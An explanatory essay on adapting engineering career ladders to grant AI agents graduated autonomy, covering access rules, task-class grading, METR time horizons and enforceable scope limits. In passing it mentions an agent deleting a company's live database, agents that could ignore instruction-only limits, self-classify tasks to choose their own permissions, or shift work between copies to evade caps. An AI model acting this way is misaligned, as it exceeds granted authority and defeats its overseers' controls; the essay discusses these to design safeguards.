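# Engineering career ladders as a template for granting AI agents graduated autonomy

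## What career ladders contain and what autonomy means for an AI agent

A career ladder is a document that describes what an employer expects of staff at each job level. For engineers, much of it covers how large a piece of work a person may own, how vaguely that work may be defined at the start, and how closely someone else checks it.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to reach a goal, for example by running code or sending messages. Its autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving its steps. A company using an agent has to decide how much autonomy to give it, and for which tasks. Engineering career ladders look like a ready-made starting point because they grade independence in steps and managers know how to read them. Whether they would work for agents depends on what employers put in them.

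### How software teams change code

Engineering ladders are written for readers who know how code gets from an engineer's computer to customers. An engineer edits a copy of the shared code and opens a pull request to propose the change. Colleagues examine the change in a code review, and merging adds the approved change to the shared code. Deploying a change means putting it to work on a running system. Production systems are the live ones that customers depend on, as opposed to copies used for testing.

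The file-storage company Dropbox maintains its own career ladder in this way. According to *Here's the latest version of our Engineering Career Framework* (Schamp, 2023), someone who wants to reword a job level writes up the change, circulates it, answers the reviewers' comments, merges the new text, and deploys it to an internal website. A corrected typo gets a light review, while a significant rewording needs several levels of approval.

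An employer can decide separately who may take each of these steps. An agent that may open pull requests but not merge them has less autonomy than one that may do both, even if both use the same AI model.

### Three ways to write a ladder

Dropbox has seven levels for engineers who do not manage people, from IC1 to IC7 (IC stands for individual contributor). The page for each level opens with a one-sentence summary and short entries on scope, reach within the organization and how the engineer has an effect. It then gives a long list of responsibilities under the headings Results, Direction, Talent, Culture and Craft. All of it is written in first-person prose. *IC1 Software Engineer* describes an engineer who executes "defined tasks", while the same entry in *IC7 Sr. Principal Software Engineer* describes company-wide goals with effects over several years and several teams.

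The Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA), which is not specific to any employer, has seven levels of responsibility: Follow, Assist, Apply, Enable, Ensure/advise, Initiate/influence, and Set strategy/inspire/mobilise. SFIA Foundation's *Alternative layout of behavioural factors* describes each level under autonomy, influence, complexity, knowledge and business skills. Autonomy has its own entry at each level, so readers can see how it increases, from close direction at level 1 to review at agreed milestones at level 3 and self-initiated work at level 5. However, the entries are prose descriptions, and the Foundation gives no test for telling "close" direction from "routine" direction.

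The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) runs the Factor Evaluation System, which gives federal jobs points on nine factors: knowledge required, supervisory controls, guidelines, complexity, scope and effect, personal contacts, purpose of contacts, physical demands, and work environment. OPM's *Introduction to the Position Classification Standards* (2009) gives every level of every factor a description and a fixed number of points. Supervisory controls, the factor closest to autonomy, has five levels, worth 25, 125, 275, 450 and 650 points. A personnel specialist matches the job to a level on each factor, adds up the points and uses a table to convert the total to a grade from GS-1 to GS-15. OPM's *Grading Information* for federal IT jobs has the same procedure and the same point ranges for GS-9 to GS-15.

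The lowest level of each document, side by side, shows how much the wording overlaps. The federal column covers supervisory controls only.

| | Dropbox IC1 | SFIA level 1, Follow | Federal Level 2-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Defined tasks, with specific guidance from the manager or technical lead | Specific instructions and guidance | Clear, detailed and specific instructions |
| Asking for help | Goes to the manager when stuck on a decision | Seeks guidance in unexpected situations | Consults the supervisor on whatever the instructions leave out |
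| Check on the work | Takes part in code reviews; no rule on who reviews the engineer's own code | Others review the work closely | Close control, in some jobs through review of progress or finished work |
| What a match yields | Evidence for a manager's judgement | A level of responsibility | 25 points towards a grade |

Only the last row differs much. The federal system also uses prose descriptions, but adds arithmetic, and a person still has to judge which description fits.

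Adding the factor scores into one total also loses information, because two jobs at the same grade can carry different amounts of supervision. An invented analyst's job might score 1,250 points for knowledge, 450 for supervisory controls, 275 for guidelines, 225 for complexity, 150 for scope and effect, and 85 for the remaining four factors. The total of 2,435 falls in the GS-11 range (2,355 to 2,750). If the analyst were supervised more closely, one level down on that factor, the total would drop by 175 to 2,260, which is a GS-10. If the analyst also had sparser written guidelines, one level up on that factor, the total would return to 2,435 and the grade to GS-11. Knowledge also counts for much more than supervision, with a maximum of 1,850 points against 650. Anyone turning a federal grade into permissions for an agent would do better to use the separate factor scores than the total.

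### What employers use ladders for

Employers use ladders mostly to set expectations and decide on pay and promotion. At Dropbox, according to Schamp, people consult the framework in hiring, performance reviews and promotions. The payments company Square gives every employee a level that "factors into compensation". Federal grades are themselves pay grades.

Todi (2021) wrote in *Sharing our Engineering Career Framework with the world* that Dropbox's ladder is "not meant to be a promotion checklist" and that its purpose is to help engineers see what their impact could look like at the next level. Under the label "No checkbox game", Dropbox's *Promotion Principles* explains that promotion recognizes results someone has already delivered at the next level over a sustained period.

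Schamp concedes that some people use the framework as a checklist anyway, because it is the only official statement of what each level requires. In a survey of 106 Dropbox engineers before the 2023 revision, more than a quarter felt that the listed responsibilities did not reflect their daily work, and more than a fifth did not clearly understand what the next level required. After the revision, nine in ten respondents to a smaller survey agreed that the text matched their work better, though some still found it wordy and vague.

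*Engineering Progression Framework v4.0* (2025), from the British bank Monzo, forbids managers to calculate an engineer's level mathematically and calls itself "a compass, not a GPS". An earlier version listed more specific behaviours, but Monzo found that engineers began "checkboxing" their progress. By contrast, Shore's *A Software Engineering Career Ladder* describes a draft from the training company OpenSesame in which each job title requires a list of named skills. An engineer becomes eligible for promotion once the manager rates them fluent in all of those skills. The manager still reaches each rating by talking to the team and watching the engineer work.

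The reluctance to use checklists makes sense for human staff. A manager can consider an unusual contribution that is not on any list, and people given a list may be tempted to collect items. But software would need conditions that are either met or not met, and the companies have deliberately left these out and rely on managers' judgement instead.

Promotions and computer permissions also differ in timing. At Square, promotions "don't unlock new responsibilities"; engineers take on larger work first and are promoted for it afterwards. But an agent without permission to merge code cannot show that it merges code well, so someone has to grant the permission, or build a safe substitute for it, before the evidence exists.

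### Level, role, capability and access

Conversations about "senior" engineers, and lately about "junior" or "senior" agents, tend to run four things together.

A job level places work on a scale of size and independence, while a role is the kind of work someone does. Schamp says one IC4 at Dropbox may work mostly as a technical lead and another mostly as an architect, and Monzo warns that "Senior and tech lead are not synonymous". *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer Career Ladder* (2026) describes Princeton University's ladder for research programmers, which has separate team-lead variants from the Lead level up, with lighter coding duties to make room for leadership. The distinction can be less clear near the top of a ladder. *Backend Engineering Roles*, from the software company GitLab's public handbook, describes positions from Staff upwards as "more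 of a role" than just a level.

Capability is what a person or an agent is able to do, and a higher level does not always require more of it. Dropbox's IC7 page sets the same expectations for coding fluency at that level as at the third, although its *IC6 Principal Software Engineer* page has them rising until the fourth. Expectations for software design stop rising at the fifth. The top two levels differ mainly in the scope at which the engineer applies those skills. The federal system separates capability from level even more sharply, because it grades the position rather than the person in it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Position Classification* lists how well the employee performs among the factors that do not determine a grade. By the same logic, a new model with better test scores has more capability, but its operator still has to decide separately whether to give it more autonomy.

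Access is the set of systems, data and credentials that a person or an agent can technically use. The Coast Guard list of things that do not determine a grade also includes security clearance, so an employee's federal grade does not show which secrets they may see. The difference between access and autonomy matters a good deal for agents. If a company tells an agent never to merge its own changes but gives it a credential that can merge, the agent has little autonomy on paper, but only its obedience to the instruction prevents it from merging those changes into the shared code.

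### Where the access rules are

Career ladders mostly lack access rules, so a company can't just adapt one for its agents. None of the nine federal factors grants or limits access to a computer system, and neither do SFIA's levels 1 to 6, Dropbox's IC1, IC6 and IC7, Monzo's levels from Associate to Senior, or OpenSesame's list of skills. Monzo does expect an Engineer I to be able to release code to production safely alongside more experienced colleagues, but it lists this as a technical skill and sets no rule about who holds the necessary permission.

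GitLab's ladder for infrastructure staff comes closest to an exception. GitLab's *Associate* describes an engineer who pairs with teammates to plan and make changes in production. One level up, in GitLab's *Intermediate*, the engineer makes those changes by following runbooks (written step-by-step procedures) and the company's change process, and asks for support when a task is complex. The intermediate engineer has more autonomy over live systems, but both entries describe how a good employee behaves, and neither specifies fewer permissions for the associate's account. Under GitLab's *Dev Career Framework*, senior engineers are likewise expected to serve as project maintainers, but the terms are on another page.

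GitLab covers permissions in a separate document, its *Access Management Policy*, which does not mention job level. Staff open a request for any new or changed access, and someone must approve it before the change happens. The company reviews existing access, adjusts it when people transfer between jobs and removes it when they leave.

GitLab's *Identity Platform*, which describes software for automating this work, gives a reason why a job title would be a poor basis for granting access. The title "Site Reliability Engineer", for people who keep the live service running, is "too vague" because several teams share it and need different access. GitLab therefore defines 16 access roles in its infrastructure department alone, and 200 to 250 across the company. A person's access role usually depends on who their manager is, since each manager usually runs one specialized team. In most of the infrastructure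 teams, an engineer and the engineering manager get the same access, even though they are at different places on the ladder.

Seniority can still affect access, because GitLab's rules can match a job title or management level as well as a team. One sample rule puts the development department's principal engineers, distinguished engineers and fellows in their own group. Another adds engineering leaders and vice presidents to an extended group for the company's online service. The platform was still in testing when GitLab described it. GitLab's *Identity and Access Management (IAM) v3* records that since 2018 the company had relied on baseline entitlements and individual requests, which staff handled mostly by hand.

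One company's handbook and one federal exclusion cannot establish how employers in general decide access, but the two agree, and the ladders without access rules fit the same pattern. Security policy usually determines access, with job level as at most one input. A template for AI agents therefore has to draw on at least two documents that different departments wrote for different purposes.

Access rules and career ladders also differ in form. GitLab writes its access rules as conditions, such as "department is development and management level is director", which software evaluates to add people to groups or remove them. Dropbox's ladder expects an IC1 to escalate, that is, to stop and ask someone with more authority, when "stuck". A human engineer and a manager can usually agree on what that means, but a program that supervises an agent has no data field that shows whether the agent is stuck.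 The same is true of "defined tasks" and "specific guidance". What would someone have to add to a career ladder before a machine could enforce it?

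## What happens when an agent is graded on a human job rubric

An employer could try putting an agent on a career ladder before adding anything to the ladder. SFIA suggests something close to this in a guide to assigning work to AI. The employer decides which of SFIA's seven levels of responsibility each task belongs to, starts the AI system on tasks at levels 1 and 2, and moves it to levels 3 and 4 "as the AI system proves reliable". Work that needs significant discretion stays under human oversight.

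SFIA offers this as an idea that "needs further exploration" and reports no trial of it. The guide doesn't specify how many tasks or what error rate would count as proof of reliability, or who decides. The step from level 2 to level 3 is also large, because a level 2 worker has "limited discretion" while a level 3 worker uses discretion to identify and respond to complex issues. An agent at level 2 has few chances to use discretion, so a clean record there is weak evidence that it would use discretion well.

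In late 2025 Cognition, which sells the software-writing agent Devin, wrote Devin a performance review. It first tried to place Devin on a standard competency matrix, a grid of skills against job levels, but found this "difficult" because it judged Devin "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution". It published a list of strengths and weaknesses instead.

According to that list, Devin did well on tasks that had clear requirements and a checkable result and would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. These included fixing security flaws flagged by a scanner, moving code to a newer framework and drafting tests. It could also explain very large codebases well enough for engineers to plan from its answers. But it couldn't take a vague project from start to finish, and it usually did worse when someone gave it more instructions partway through a task. Cognition notes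 that a colleague can, by contrast, coach a human junior during a task. Few career ladders would list the ability to take a correction mid-task, because employers assume nearly everyone they hire has it.

Cognition is describing its own product, and it published neither the matrix nor the ratings, so outsiders can't check the placement. Its main figure is that users merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents' public activity, put the merge rate at 60.3% across 63,599 pull requests over eight weeks in the summer of 2026. The two figures cover different code and different periods, so the gap between them means little. Neither would place Devin on a ladder, because a merge rate counts a one-line fix and a redesign equally, and it can rise just because people give the agent easier work.

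### Job levels as thresholds and goals at AI companies

AI companies have also compared their models with job levels, mostly to judge risk or progress. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks links certain capabilities to stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company added a threshold for AI research. ETO AGORA's archived copy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, defines it as the ability either to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or to dramatically accelerate AI development.

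By February 2026 Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a staff survey. It asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in L4", a replacement for an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools. Five initially chose an answer other than the lowest, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, though one never directly answered the question.

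METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the survey questions and criticized the method in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% had to give the same answer. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and the table containing the question was about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, given its earlier trials of how AI affects developers' productivity. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based that view on its own tests and on months of public use.

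Anthropic repeated the exercise with 18 employees for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the results, reports that one of them thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. So employees of the same company who knew the job disagreed about whether the model had reached the lowest rung.

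Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) no longer mentions entry-level staff. A model now crosses the threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

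The two conditions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". METR (2026) tested its successor, Mythos 5.2, and called it a substantial step up on tasks with verifiable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Yet METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate.

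In autumn 2025, OpenAI adopted a job title as a goal, aiming to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had succeeded "according to our measurements". OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

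The announcement reports many measurements but no pass mark. In mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. This fits the definition, which includes human direction, but it means that a manager who heard only the word "intern" would not know how much supervision to plan for.

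OpenAI's definition describes only some kinds of task. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of research work, every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Researchers may be keeping the planning for themselves, or the agents may be bad at it. Usage figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

### When one level is a good summary

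A job level compresses many ratings into one. This works well if people who are good at one part of a job tend to be good at the other parts too.

Suppose a company rates its engineers on four skills, the ratings have the same mean and spread for each skill, and the average correlation between pairs of skills is *r*. Differences between engineers' average ratings then account for (1 + 3*r*)/4 of the variation in the ratings. The rest comes from differences among each engineer's own skills, which the average hides. If *r* is 0.8, the averages account for 85% of the variation. If *r* is 0.2, they account for 40%, and a typical skill rating is about three quarters of a standard deviation from the engineer's own average.

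Cognition's review suggests that agents are nearer the uneven end, and they are still uneven despite having improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that solved two open problems in black-hole physics and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In Anthropic's tests of biological risk, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the same model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overrated minor variations on existing work. An employer who hired a person with those achievements probably wouldn't think to check whether they could recognize a new idea.

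### Average, weakest skill or task class

A single grade can hide information about an agent. In a hypothetical example, a company rates two agents from 1 to 5 and requires at least a 3 before an agent may work without a person approving each step.

| Skill | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding existing code | 3 | 5 |
| Carrying out a well-specified change | 3 | 4 |
| Working from a vague request | 3 | 2 |
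| Adapting when instructions change | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |
| Weakest skill | 3 | 1 |

If the company grades by the average, both agents pass. This rule is the easiest to apply and explain, but it lets Agent B work unsupervised on the task it does worst, serving a customer who keeps changing the request. Its skill at reading code won't prevent the damage. Federal job grades have the same weakness because they are based on a total of factor scores.

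If the company grades by the weakest skill, Agent A passes and Agent B needs approval for every step. That is safe, but the company loses the benefit of Agent B on well-specified changes, which it handles better than Agent A. The rule also gets harsher as the company rates more skills, because an extra rating can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose an agent deserves a 3 on everything, and each rating independently has a 10% chance of coming out too low. The agent then has a 34% chance of wrongly failing if the company rates four skills, and a 65% chance if it rates ten.

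Anthropic's old comparison with an entry-level researcher works much like a weakest-skill rule, since a model that lacks one essential part of the job can't fully automate it. That makes it a cautious way to decide how much to trust an agent, but a much less cautious way to decide whether an agent is harmless. METR made this point about the Opus 4.6 assessment, noting that if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction, it would fall short of full automation but could still speed up AI progress enormously.

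The remaining option is to grade the agent separately for each task class, a group of similar tasks. The company bases each grade on the agent's weakest skill among those the task class requires.

| Task class | Skills it calls on | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about the code | Understanding | 3 | 5 |
| Upgrading a software library from fixed instructions | Understanding, well-specified change | 3 | 4 |
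| Building a feature from a vague request | Understanding, well-specified change, vague request | 3 | 2 |
| Building a feature while the customer revises it | All four | 3 | 1 |

Agent B can now answer questions and upgrade libraries without step-by-step approval, and a person approves its steps on the other two classes. The company could skip the skill ratings and use the agent's record in each class, such as its correction rate, the share of its outputs that a reviewer had to change. This measures the actual work, whereas a skill rating requires someone to guess how the skill will carry over.

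The main drawback is the extra administrative work. A company with five agents and 20 task classes has 100 grades to maintain instead of five. If each grade takes 50 reviewed tasks to establish, that's 5,000 reviews instead of 250, and the company may have to repeat many of them when a vendor replaces the underlying model. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* mentions evaluating models across more than 100 categories of software engineering. A vendor's evaluations can serve thousands of customers, but a single customer would probably see only a handful of tasks a year in many of those categories.

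Someone also has to classify each task, and may get it wrong. A request that looks like a library upgrade can turn out to need a redesign. If the agent classifies its own tasks, it in effect chooses its own permissions.

A company can reduce the work by splitting a class only when the split would change what the agent may do. If reviewers rarely correct Agent B's library upgrades in either of two programming languages, one class is enough for both. But a class that is too broad brings back the problem with averages. If reviewers correct 2% of an agent's library upgrades and 30% of its changes to how a database organizes its records, a class of 90 upgrades and ten database changes has an expected correction rate of 4.8%. That looks fine, even though nearly a third of the database changes need fixing.

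Grading by task class still seems the best of the three, provided there are only a few classes and any task outside them gets the lowest grade. It does create a review burden, but a company can see that burden and budget for it. With an average, the company may not find out about the weak skill until the agent has done some damage.

### Human engineers are uneven too

People also have uneven skills, and companies manage with one level per person. At Dropbox, for example, a technical lead and an architect can share a level. If a single level is enough for people, it might be enough for agents.

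Cognition says that human engineers "tend to cluster around a level", but it offers no data. Public evidence on how strongly engineers' ratings correlate across skills seems to be lacking. Employers that rate staff skill by skill, as OpenSesame's draft ladder requires, could calculate this correlation from their own records. The result would overstate how even engineers' skills are, because managers who think well of someone tend to rate that person highly on everything. Managers also know an engineer's current level when they give the ratings, and may expect senior engineers to be senior in every skill.

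The case for task classes doesn't depend much on that number, though. An engineer's level mainly affects pay and expectations, and a manager still chooses which work to hand over. A manager who knows that an engineer is careless with databases gives that work to someone else, whatever the engineer's level. In effect, the manager keeps an unwritten grade for each kind of work. Software that grants permissions from a single stored level doesn't have those separate grades.

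An agent's weakness can also do more damage than a person's, because a company can run many copies at once. Cognition describes customers sending a "fleet of Devins" through all their code repositories in parallel. An engineer who misunderstands one step of a migration may spoil a few files before a colleague notices, but copies of an agent with that misunderstanding could make the mistake in every repository the same afternoon.

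## How much work an agent may own

After a company sorts its work into task classes, it must decide how large a piece of work an agent may take on alone in each class. In a career ladder, this is scope, meaning the size of the work someone owns and how far its effects reach.

### From a defined task to a company goal

Dropbox engineers start with defined tasks at IC1 and take on longer and broader work as they move up. In *IC2 Quality Engineer*, the engineer carries out defined projects for the team's goals. In *IC3 Reliability Engineer*, the engineer owns projects that serve quarterly goals, and in *IC4 Data Engineer*, the engineer owns the team's goals for a half-year or a year. By IC6, the goals last several years and involve several teams.

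End of Line Blog's *Software engineer career levels*, by a former Amazon engineer, gives examples of the work engineers own at each level. A junior engineer gets a task, such as making the database store a second email address for each customer. A mid-level engineer gets the whole feature, including the profile page where customers enter the address and a use for it, such as password resets. A senior engineer gets a project, such as letting customers log in through Google, Microsoft or Apple. The author separates features from projects by asking whether one person could deliver the work in a reasonable time. That test doesn't carry over to agents, because a company can run as many copies of an agent as it will pay for.

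One of the nine federal factors, "scope and effect," grades how far the effects of a job reach, regardless of how long the work takes. The scale runs from routine work that matters little outside the immediate unit to work that is vital to an agency's mission or affects large numbers of people over the long term. A job made up of five-minute decisions can score well on this factor if enough people depend on them.

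### Jaques's time-span of discretion

In the 1950s, while working with the Glacier Metal Company in London, the psychologist Elliott Jaques proposed grading jobs by time-span of discretion alone. This is the longest time that someone in the job can use their own judgement before a manager can tell whether it was good enough. To find it, an analyst asks the manager which task runs longest without review, and when it is due. If an inspector checks a machine operator's output every afternoon, the operator's time-span is less than a day. A product designer whose choices can't be judged for two years has a time-span of two years.

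Jaques's main evidence came from asking employees in confidence what pay they would consider fair for their work. He reported that people with the same time-span named similar sums even when their occupations differed. Roy Richardson's *Fair Pay and Work* (1971), a study at the American manufacturer Honeywell, also found a strong correlation between time-span and the pay that staff thought fair.

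This is weaker support than it looks, because time-span, rank and pay tend to rise together, so the correlation could appear even if people judged fairness purely by rank. The measurement also relies on the manager's account of the job, and many managers never set an explicit deadline. For some jobs, the measure seems plainly wrong. An air traffic controller finds out within minutes whether an instruction was sound, so the job has a very short time-span and, on Jaques's theory, very little responsibility.

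Jaques's question about when a bad decision would come to light is still useful for agents. In the email example, the junior engineer could store all of a customer's addresses as one piece of text with separators, or put them in a separate table. An agent might make that choice in seconds and pass every test the same day. If the choice was poor, the team may only find out months later, when another feature needs to search the addresses.

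### How METR measures task length

METR also uses time, but to measure task difficulty. It introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR's statistical model predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

METR first times people on its tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, METR records two hours. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times.

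Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. As METR (2026) explains in a post on its modelling assumptions, there are about 230 tasks, and the model for an agent's chance of success on a task of length *t* is equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of *h* and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. It can then turn the formula around to get the task length for any required success rate *p*:

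*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

With *p* at 0.8, this gives the 80% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may also be far from 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would not help with the tasks it always fails, but a company that could recognize those tasks in advance could avoid assigning them to it.

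### Current values

In early 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks, many of which have human completion times that were guessed rather than measured. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people.

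Those tasks are too easy to measure newer models reliably. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours with that set are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Twelve hours is therefore probably too low for today's best models on this kind of work.

In November, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

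The figures from everyday work are far lower. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons. He used a broader index of AI capability to extrapolate METR's measure to September's best models, and got 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data, and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

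Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, and some from staff handing agents tasks nobody could have completed. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike much of a company's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A company would do better to rely on its own records than on a published horizon.

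### Why a 50% horizon can't be a permission limit

If a company let an agent work alone on anything up to its 50% horizon, the longest permitted tasks would fail half the time. Few managers would accept that, so the company would have to limit the agent to shorter tasks, which it completes more reliably.

For GPT-5, the permitted task length shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdko, a user of the forum LessWrong. Putting that figure and its 50% horizon of 137 minutes into METR's formula gives a β of about 0.81, which determines the other rows.

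| Required success rate | Longest permitted task | Failures per 1,000 tasks of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 500 |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 200 |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 100 |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 50 |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 10 |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds | 1 |

At 99% reliability, the agent may do almost nothing. A newer model doesn't necessarily fix this. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour, despite its 12 hours at 50%. The same calculation gives it less than 30 seconds at 99%, so a much more capable model would get a slightly stricter limit than GPT-5. (METR changed its tasks and corrected its fitting method between the two estimates, so the comparison is rough.)

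That result reflects the formula more than Opus 4.6. METR points out that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and that these failures flatten the whole curve. It doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them accurately.

The lower rows of the table have a further problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. So a company that cut its limit from 25 minutes to 4 might lose most of the agent's useful work and gain very little reliability.

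The type of task may matter more than its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A single limit on task length would be too strict for the checks or too loose for the coding.

### Long tasks and harmful tasks

A time limit also ignores how much damage a failure does. A one-minute command can destroy a database, as happened when an agent deleted data at the software company PocketOS. But if a week of work in an isolated copy of the code fails, the company can delete the copy.

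Suppose an agent spends a week rewriting a program in an isolated copy, with an even chance of failing. A failure wastes $400 of computing and reviewers' time, so the expected loss is $200. The agent also runs a one-minute clean-up command on the live customer database. The command goes wrong once in 1,000 runs, but each failure costs $1 million, so the expected loss is $1,000 per run. That is five times the expected loss from the rewrite, even though the command is 500 times less likely to fail.

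The required success rate therefore depends on the harm. If a company will accept an expected loss of $10 per task, an agent whose failures cost $20 needs to succeed only half the time. If a failure costs $10,000, the agent needs to succeed 99.9% of the time. No published horizon comes close to supporting 99.9% for tasks of any useful length. Giving the agent a copy to work on or a way to undo its changes makes failures cheaper, and this is usually easier than proving that the agent almost never fails.

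This is why time horizons seem to me the wrong basis for permissions, though they are useful for planning.

A manager can use them to guess how many of an agent's long attempts will be worth keeping and how much review time to set aside. What the agent may do without asking should depend mainly on how far an error could spread. Once someone merges the isolated rewrite, it is no longer disposable, so the company needs its strict check at that point, however long the work took.

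### Scope as a set of fields

Software can't enforce "owns projects in service of quarterly goals", but it can enforce a list of limits. Five fields cover most of what scope means for an agent:

- **Code and systems:** the repositories and services the agent may change. Anything missing from the list is off limits.
- **Spending:** the most the agent may spend on computing and paid services. The limit has to be on the account that pays, since an agent can overlook a limit in its instructions.
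- **Running time:** how long the agent may work before a separate program stops it. This catches agents that are stuck in a loop, but it doesn't measure difficulty, because a fast agent can do a lot in ten minutes.
- **Users affected:** how many customers may encounter the change. Many companies already release new code to a small share of customers first, and the release system can hold the agent to that share.
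- **Undo:** whether the company can reverse the action, and how quickly. The safest default is to treat an action as permanent until someone has tested the reversal.

Here is how a company might fill them in for End of Line Blog's junior task and senior project. The limits are invented.

| Field | Junior: store a second email address | Senior: add login through Google, Microsoft and Apple |
|---|---|---|
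| Code and systems | The database layer of the customer-profile service, in a test copy | The new login service and the website's login page; proposals only for the authentication service, which another team owns |
| Spending | $20 for the task | $2,000 a month |
| Running time | 2 hours, then stop | 12 hours per run, then report to a person |
| Users affected | None | Up to 1% of customers; a person approves any increase |
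| Undo | Everything, by deleting the test copy | Everything live, within five minutes, by switching the new login off; no deleting accounts or emailing customers |

The senior column allows much more, but it omits much of the senior engineer's job. According to the blog, that engineer also persuades the other team to accept changes, leads a squad for several months and tracks whether the new login helps the business. A company could give an agent every permission in the column and still need a person to do those things.

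Some of the fields are also harder to fill in than they look. The number of users affected may be unknown in advance if other programs rely on the code the agent changes. Whether an action can be undone depends on when someone tries. If an agent adds a table for email addresses, removing it is harmless while it is empty, but once customers have entered their addresses, removing it destroys their data.

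### Small changes that add up

An agent can stay within the limits on every task and still have a large effect overall. With a limit of $20 per task, it can spend up to $10,000 in a day by doing 500 tasks. If each of 30 changes reaches a different 1% of customers, together they reach 30%. The risk of failure also grows with the number of tasks. An agent that succeeds at 99% of its tasks has only a 37% chance of completing 100 independent tasks without a failure.

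The company can partly address this by capping spending and the number of affected customers per day as well as per task. It can also count all copies of an agent together, since otherwise an agent that reaches its limit could pass the rest of the work to another copy.

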